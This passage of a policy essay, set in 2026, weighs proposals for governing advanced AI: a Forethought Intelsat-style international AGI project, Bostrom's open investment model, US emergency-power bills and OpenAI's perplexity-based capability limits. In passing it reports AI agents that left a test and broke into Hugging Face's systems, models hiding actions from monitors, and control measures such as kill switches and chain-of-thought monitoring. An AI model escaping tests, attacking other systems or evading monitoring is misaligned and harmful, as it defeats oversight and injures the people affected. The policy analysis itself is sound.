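Forethought would restrict the coalition to democracies, partly because the United States would never give up enough power for the whole world to run the project. MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Their most contestable argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas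 going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only one. Orders of magnitude may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of moral views, which is what they want to protect, but the billions of people excluded have no particular reason to accept that measure.

Under the proposal, the arrangement would be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with AGI, and people should do better at it after more thought and with AI's help. In Schmitt's terms, this is closer to a sovereign dictatorship than a commissarial one, since it would end with a new system of government. Voting shares would stay fixed in the meantime so that no country could outvote everyone else by mass-producing digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair if the interim lasted a long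 time.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill gives a concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

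The United States would own 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models, would share another 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries would get votes, in proportion to their ownership, so the United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which values the AI follows, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To pass them, the United States would need the support of at least five other founders, but it could block any decision by itself.

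This check on American power is weaker in the draft treaty that MacAskill attaches. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes but not the separate consent of the founders. It also has no rule for counting shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. Adding a line or two to the draft would fix both problems.

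MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards in addition to votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. He mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides a secret number in a curve and gives each participant one point on it. If it takes six points to determine the curve, any six of the nine founders can recover the secret, but five learn nothing about it.

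Both measures guard against the American government taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Encryption works best for a model in storage, because somebody has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. MacAskill concedes in the Forethought footnotes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Under a milder variant, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if the others broke the agreement.

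The draft leaves the permanent arrangements almost entirely open. Members would have to make them within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether they had developed it. The draft doesn't name anyone to convene the negotiations or provide for what happens if they fail. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could block a successor it disliked. The interim arrangement would then presumably continue.

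### What the monopoly is for, and who has no vote

A developer whose closest rival is three months behind can pause for about three months before losing the lead. A monopoly could pause for longer. Forethought especially values this during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself and the ability to stop for even a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". A monopoly could also hold back dangerous uses of AI, and it would have fewer copies of the weights to protect from theft.

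MacAskill wants the project to begin by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it gets decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He argues that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, so a month of delay is worth more once they exist than it is now. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause near the end, and the people running the project would be just as tempted not to stop.

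The monopoly need not cover all AI. Under the draft treaty, a member needs permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and must accept checks to confirm that the model can't do much to automate AI research. A companion note in the Forethought series argues for limiting only the most dangerous capabilities while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

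Most of humanity would have no vote during this period. The nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's people, and India, Brazil, France and all of Africa would start outside. Other countries could join by investing, but a seat on the board would require more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is $10 billion. Countries that stay out but stop training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that nobody will use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade, and the project would decide which countries had refused. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single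 country making every decision.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. One answer was a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains that the government hoped to spread American influence in developing countries and wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other nations.

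The United States wanted a quick deal, so it negotiated with a small group of allies and postponed the hard questions. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States had 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, and therefore some European support. For some of these, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

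Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Negotiations for definitive agreements began the same year, as the interim ones required. The new agreements came into force in February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim ones. They capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself in a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries lost interest in keeping Intelsat a public body, the Cold War ended, and in 2001 it became a private company.

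### Whether the same pressures would work on an AGI project

The United States lost its majority in 1973, before most of that competition. The loss owed more to a 1964 agreement, in which the Europeans accepted American dominance in return for a commitment that the United States would convene new talks and that every party would help determine policy. MacAskill's draft treaty contains a similar but less detailed commitment, and it is uncertain whether the United States would keep it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the United States cut Britain off from jointly developed nuclear technology in 1946 despite a written commitment to continue cooperating. He adds that if Congress passes a law overriding a treaty, the other countries have no remedy in American courts.

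The allies also had leverage, because the United States needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and to build or permit ground stations. They expected to gain more, because all sides thought the American lead in satellites would shrink. For AGI, as Forethought points out, the allies would start in a stronger position, because American companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips. But much of that leverage would disappear once the project owned enough chips. Under MacAskill's timetable, the decisive negotiations could take place as late as five years after AGI, when the allies might have little left to withhold. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves say the United States may be less willing to trade away its later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

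Another reason the United States could give up control of Intelsat was that it had already used that control to obtain the geostationary system it preferred. It cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and later influence mattered less. Control of AGI, by contrast, might become more valuable every year.

Competition would be the hardest of these pressures to reproduce. Other organisations could weaken Intelsat by launching satellites and laying cables, but members of the AGI project would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside it, and a project with a superintelligence might be able to stop everybody else from doing so.

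If the project's lead were modest, rivals could catch up and allies would keep their leverage. Intelsat would then be quite a good precedent, but the project would also be unlikely to become a world government. The precedent is weakest in the case that most worries MacAskill and Hadshar, where the lead is large enough that the project could become one. Intelsat is also only one case, and the market for its technology is worth around $23 billion today, compared with more than $600 billion for AI.

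### A project run by the United States alone

The United States might centralise AGI development without waiting for a coalition. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes this scenario and considers how to make it less dangerous, without endorsing it. She sees one clear advantage over private companies: a single project could set its own thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would ignore them.

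Her most important safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. The United States already has a board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities, but the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations. Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. The project's engineers would have to show the board, with evidence, that it was safe to begin training a large model, to continue after the main phase of training, to use the model internally and to give it new permissions. Each step would need a supermajority. Any technical employee could halt a training run at once, but longer halts would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say.

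Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely and that the project should be prepared to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. She also wants one team to estimate the risks and another, separate from the people building the AI, to track China's progress, so that nobody can exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster.

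This partly satisfies Rossiter, who did not want the holder of a power to judge whether it was still needed. But the board would rule only on technical safety, not on how the government used the AI strategically, and the plan has no condition for letting private companies build frontier models again. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her scope, though she advises the project to prepare for insiders attempting a coup. She suggests that stopping them might take emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

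Her security rules also conflict with MacAskill's, which would give kill switches to the leaders of eight foreign countries. She would disconnect the data centres from outside networks, which she notes would make remote shutdown impossible. The foreign leaders could hardly use their switches without some remote connection. A project may therefore have to choose between keeping its models safe from theft and protecting its partners from the host government.

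### Bostrom's alternative: companies that anyone can own

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would keep AGI development in companies and let people, companies and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the developers and could stop them from training or releasing unsafe models, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model, and he proposes it tentatively, so that people can compare it with the alternatives.

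He prefers property rights to a new treaty because they are familiar and hard to override. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue too. Rich and powerful investors in many countries would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Nothing could go ahead without the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a government project needs only the government's approval.

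Bostrom also disputes that a government project would be more representative, because one run by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Control of an American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small. People outside the United States who have no savings would have no vote under either arrangement, although Bostrom hopes that governments or charities would buy shares on their behalf.

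Bostrom's model avoids a government monopoly but can still allow a private one. He does not choose between several competing companies and a single company that the United States protects from competition. If several companies compete, none has much room to pause, which is the problem MacAskill set out to solve. A single company could pause, but it might also gain the decisive lead that people fear. Shareholders' rights would then offer little protection if no court could enforce them against the company or whoever had seized it.

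### Getting the power back

Hadshar had earlier viewed centralisation less favourably. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson guessed that a single project would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain.

The main objection to a temporary monopoly is that nobody could force a government with decisive power to give it up. Courts and treaties restrain governments because governments need other people's cooperation, as the early Roman dictators did. If AI did most of the work in the economy and ran the army, the people who controlled it would need hardly anyone's cooperation. They could then ignore the renegotiation date in MacAskill's treaty.

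Safeguards therefore have to take effect before the project becomes that powerful, or be part of the AI itself. Bostrom suggests a kill switch in which each participating country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, shutting the project down would take six countries withholding their messages. Like a sunset clause, this ends the project's power unless enough countries act to continue it. The host government could still remove the mechanism or run a copy of the model elsewhere, so its partners would need inspectors who could detect this in time.

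Forethought's draft treaty also calls for limits on the AI's instructions, so that it can't be loyal to any single country or person. If an American president seized the data centres, the AI would then refuse to help. This needs very reliable alignment. The project must also be able to correct the AI's mistakes, and anyone who can do that may be able to remove the limits too.

Another option is to negotiate earlier, while the allies still have bargaining power. In a separate proposal in the Forethought series, the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would convene other countries to draft treaties. MacAskill isn't sure that the enforcement or the technical details would work. A month also looks very short, given that the allies took more than two years to negotiate Intelsat's definitive agreements.

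## Two objections: control will outlast the danger, or end too soon

Some critics of temporary restrictions on AI expect them to outlast the danger, because governments rarely give back all the power they gain in a crisis. Others expect pressure from companies and foreign competition to end the restrictions while AI is still dangerous, and conclude that some limits should be permanent from the start.

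### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the first problem in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He compared government power to a ratchet, a wheel that turns easily one way and resists turning back. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives up some of them, but it keeps more than it would have had without the crisis, so it starts the next crisis with more power.

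To administer new powers, the government sets up an agency and hires staff whose careers depend on it. The agency's decisions also benefit particular groups, such as farmers who receive a guaranteed price or companies that a licence protects from competitors. When the crisis ends, the staff and these groups have a lot to lose and will lobby to keep the programme. The taxpayers and customers who pay for it usually each lose too little to organise against it.

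Court rulings can also help emergency powers outlast the emergency. Judges are reluctant to overrule a government during an emergency, and later governments can cite the judges' reasons. In 1934, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a temporary Minnesota law that delayed foreclosures during the Depression, although the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. The ruling remained a precedent after the law expired.

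Higgs emphasized changes in what the public believes. People who have lived under a control for years stop thinking of it as exceptional, and some decide that it worked, so a control can have lasting effects even if it ends on time. Most of the agencies that ran American industry during the First World War closed soon afterwards, but officials copied them in the 1930s.

The theory is hard to test because government also grew in years without a crisis. Showing that a crisis left it permanently more powerful requires estimating how much it would have grown anyway, but Higgs relies mainly on the histories of particular laws and agencies. Studies that count how states of emergency ended are a more direct test. His mechanism also doesn't imply that every control survives. It best explains the survival of controls that benefit a well-organised group.

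### Why AI controls might be especially hard to remove

To enforce a limit on AI, a government needs to monitor companies and perhaps their customers, and the same monitoring can serve other purposes. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and to suspend any user whom the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a serious incident. But the companies would already have built a tool for cutting off individual users, and a later Congress could let officials use it more freely.

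Some companies would also profit from controls that keep newcomers out, which is the usual complaint about Amodei's proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give another group a reason to want permanent controls. It would require each of the largest developers to hire a government-licensed private organisation to assess it, and the assessors' income would depend on the law staying in force. But this requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would do little to keep small newcomers out.

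The hardest problem is probably that the danger will have no visible end. A war ends with a surrender or an armistice, but a model's safety this year is only weak evidence that a more capable one will be safe next year. If no catastrophe happens, supporters of a restriction can say it worked, and opponents can say there was never any danger. The public will blame an official who lifts a restriction just before a disaster, but hardly anyone will complain if it ends a year late, because people can't see the products that the delay prevented.

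An October 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of AI could lead officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Its main concern is state governors. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but often defined "disaster" broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Under many of these laws, a governor who declares a disaster can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

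Cato wants legislatures to adopt these reforms before a crisis:

- Governors should need objective, verifiable findings to declare an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own internal warning would not be enough.
- A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- An approved declaration should expire after a fixed period, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
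- The law should list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones.

Cato supports this with examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato complains that these limits came after governors had used the powers. But the limits are also evidence against a strict version of the ratchet, because governors in both states ended up with less power to extend emergencies than they had before the pandemic.

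### Two emergency powers from July 2026

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act dates from the same week and was still in a House committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, legislative database entry). The two bills grant quite different emergency powers.

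| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened |
| Main targets | Development, release or internal use of a model | Running a model, or access to it |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, with unlimited renewals | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | Within 10 days, with a decision within 30 days | Within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days; silence means refusal |
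| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order | Within 60 days |
| Congress | Receives every order within 3 days | Receives a report |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is looser than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or escape its developer's control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

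Orders under the bill expire unless the Secretary acts. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, but must make a written finding and issue a final order to continue the restriction. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Stopping a model for more than a year would take a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals, none of which Congress would vote on.

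The same official, the Secretary, would make all these decisions. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary may also choose the officer who hears a developer's appeal. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met, which is more than the June order against Anthropic offered. But the bill would fail Rossiter's tests on who begins and ends an emergency.

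Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June order lasted eighteen days, so a similar order under this bill could end without a judge ever examining it. The Secretary would not have to publish it, either.

Some features of the bill do work against a ratchet. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, though an official who gave another reason might be able to get around this. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, so only Congress could extend it to smaller ones. However, the emergency power has no expiry date.

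Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would qualify. So would a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if it did no harm. The definition excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", which could be a serious gap. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began during such a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the definition did not cover it. The government could have replied that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's systems.

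An order under this bill would have no end date, and the Secretary would not have to state conditions for lifting it or review it later. A company that needed three months to fix its model would have missed the deadlines for both appeals and could only try to persuade the Secretary to lift the order. The department would also update the definitions of covered companies and models by rule every year, which would let it extend its own reach without returning to Congress. That is much closer to what Higgs feared than anything in the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Neither bill would meet Cato's demand for legislative approval.

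### Keeping the powers in reserve

Governments could also prepare to restrict AI without restricting it yet. Winter and Bullock assume in *Radical Optionality* that AI may transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that some regulation will eventually be necessary and that governments need a long time to build competent institutions. They write that if governments wait until the dangers are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

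They therefore want governments to build expertise and legal authority now. Companies would report on their most advanced models, employees could report dangers without fear of retaliation, and governments would learn to test models before release and share information with close allies. Agencies could also update legal definitions themselves, which is faster than amending a statute. Winter and Bullock think this would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies. They prefer this approach to leaving safety to the market, where competition can lead companies to spend too little on it, and to imposing strict rules now, which could push development abroad and might target the wrong thing.

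Powers that nobody uses should be less subject to the ratchet, because courts set no precedents about them, companies don't adapt to them, and the public doesn't get used to them. But the agency still has staff and a budget from its first day, and later officials can use its authority for purposes that lawmakers never considered. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies, but President Roosevelt relied on it in 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks. Flexible definitions would make this kind of reuse easier.

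Expertise carries less of this risk than legal authority does, because a government that can test models itself can better tell when a danger has passed. Expertise therefore helps to end restrictions as well as start them, while a standing power to halt development mainly makes them easier to start. Someone who worries that controls will outlast the danger could accept most of what Winter and Bullock propose and still want Congress to grant any power to halt development separately, for a limited time.

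Critics on the other side object that radical optionality restricts very little, and so may come too late if the danger is already here, as many AI researchers now believe.

### The case for permanent limits

A restriction on frontier AI has powerful opponents from the day it starts, because the companies it binds lose money every week and can afford lobbyists. The people it protects can't point to a disaster that didn't happen, so they have less reason to organise. This reverses Higgs's account of clients and taxpayers, because the well-organised group wants the control to end. Foreign competition helps that group, since every impressive new Chinese model makes the restriction look more damaging.

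In Washington the political pressure in 2026 ran mostly against restriction. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. (He was proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general and apparently didn't know that the word already had a meaning.)

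A law that creates one restriction can also remove another. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the act targets.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's continued resolve. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. In their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they complain that AI companies claim to want to slow down while investing hundreds of billions of dollars in racing ahead.

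The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the plan, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later introduced instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The first version could have banned AI that was only as good as people at many things, which some would say already exists. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

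Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The sponsors' one-page summary sets no computing threshold for the "advanced AI" covered by the pause, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. A permanent licensing system would therefore replace the pause, as the sponsors openly say.

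That exit criterion measures an institution's progress and only indirectly the safety of AI. If a president who disliked the department left posts empty, or the Senate refused to confirm its secretary, the pause would continue even if researchers had solved the safety problem. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the new staff write weak rules, and the pause could then end too soon.

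Some limits would be permanent. Casar says the bill bans AI that builds AI, as well as models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons or that try to deceive people or escape their oversight, Scripps News reports. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this would apply to certain company decision-makers and outsiders who acted recklessly. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo says means being forcibly shut down and legally dissolved. They could also have to surrender their technology for destruction.

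### Replies to the ban

One difficulty is deciding when a model has become superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have surpassed people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to judge when improvements across enough tasks became unacceptable. Developers also often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company could test a finished model and discover that it had already broken the law. The recklessness requirement would presumably protect a careful developer from prison.

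TechRadar also raises the familiar worry that companies abroad could build what American companies are barred from building. To address this, the bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a pause with China. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies are not trapped in a race, which he said "is not a law of nature." He may be right about the companies as a group, but a country that stops alone still depends on what other countries choose to do.

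Other critics dispute the goal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely and let everyone direct it, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI prefers limits that rise as safety methods improve. Under a permanent ban, people would lose the benefits of superintelligence even if somebody later learned to build it safely. The earlier illustration of the break-even chance of permanence sets the loss from a permanent restriction at 100. With that figure, a ban that was certain to last would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 10.5 percentage points.

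Congress can repeal any statute, so even a permanent ban could end. But it would stay in force until Congress repealed it, because no agency could lift it by finding that conditions had improved. Opponents would need a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. That is a substantial obstacle to lobbyists, but the bill has to overcome the same obstacle to become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar.

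### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after petitioning a federal court and proving its case, and no other agency or official could suspend one at all.

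Critics also objected to the rules for outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft, which would let them register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license them. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

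The complaint about evaluators seems hard to answer, because developers would choose and pay the evaluators. The dispute over courts is more balanced. Anyone worried about the ratchet should welcome a rule that requires an independent judge to agree before an executive can suspend a model, and Rossiter's second condition supports such a rule. Anthropic would also benefit from the rule, and had good reason to want one after the June order.

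The risk of the rule depends on how quickly a court can act. If an agent is attacking hospitals, even a few days could be too long. A compromise would let an official suspend a model at once but make the order lapse within, say, two weeks unless a court confirmed it. Cato's 14-day rule works in much the same way, with a legislature in place of the court. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days and requires no outside confirmation even then.

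### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about who will push harder once a restriction is in force, and both objections could be right about different parts of the same regime. Leading companies will fight a pause because it does them a lot of harm, but they can live with audits and reporting duties, which may also slow down newcomers. The June order roughly fits this pattern, since the suspension soon ended but Anthropic's commitments to the authorities did not. One case is not much evidence, but if others are similar, temporary regimes will tend to lose the controls that reduce risk most and keep the ones that companies find easiest to accept.

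The two sides also disagree about whether the danger will pass. If researchers learn to align very capable AI within a few years, a control that remains for decades is a failure. But if each new generation of models brings new dangers, a long-lasting control may still be needed, and the main risk is that it ends too early. Nobody can settle this from history, because the answer depends on how AI and safety research develop.

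How fast a catastrophe could happen also matters. Months of warning would leave time to wait for a judge or a vote in Congress. But people who expect a swarm of agents to do its damage in a weekend need someone who can act alone, and they have to rely on checks applied afterwards to limit that person's power.

The remaining question is whether officials ever refuse to renew a restriction. The FRONTIER Act relies on a Secretary of Commerce who has twice found a model dangerous to look at the evidence again 90 days later and sometimes reach a different conclusion. If officials almost always renew, the requirement for a fresh finding will add paperwork but rarely end a restriction.

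## What would have to be true before restrictions are lifted

An official deciding whether to renew a restriction on AI needs to know what would count as a reason to end it. The proposed reasons differ greatly. OpenAI wants evidence that researchers can monitor its models. The signatories of a 2025 public statement want scientists and the public to agree. A draft treaty would keep restrictions in place until the whole field of AI safety matures, while a US Senate bill sets a number of years. Anthropic expects to loosen the limits on its own AI systems as it comes to trust them.

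These exit criteria can be compared by asking whether outsiders can observe that a criterion holds, whether anybody can meet it, who certifies it, and what happens if nobody decides.

### OpenAI's rising limits

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits based mainly on technical criteria. OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, suggests two principles. One is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and people's own abilities improve. The other is that a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can monitor the model, because models have become harder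 to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Companies need a common measure of capability to know when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log p. Its log-perplexity is the average error over an unseen text, and a lower number means better predictions.

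GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores of 0.70 to 0.68, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

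He also thinks that AI could start discovering better ways to train models, perhaps in 2027, as suddenly as it began solving mathematical problems, and that monitoring probably won't improve fast enough to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

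Pachocki acknowledges that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare, because they use different test texts and train on different data. The way a model divides words into tokens also affects its score. Suppose one model splits "unlock" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, while another treats it as one token and gives it 25%. Both give the whole word a probability of 25%, but the average error per token is 0.69 for the first and 1.39 for the second. Measuring the error per letter would correct for this, though the companies would still have to agree on a text.

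Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score either. If it were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.65 would halve what remained. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger gains in ability.

The most serious problem is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train models further, for example to reason step by step, which can make them far more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed OpenAI to build its reasoning models. Still, Ajeya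 Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to set limits around, and one of her colleagues prefers it to computing power alone because companies keep getting more from the same amount of computation.

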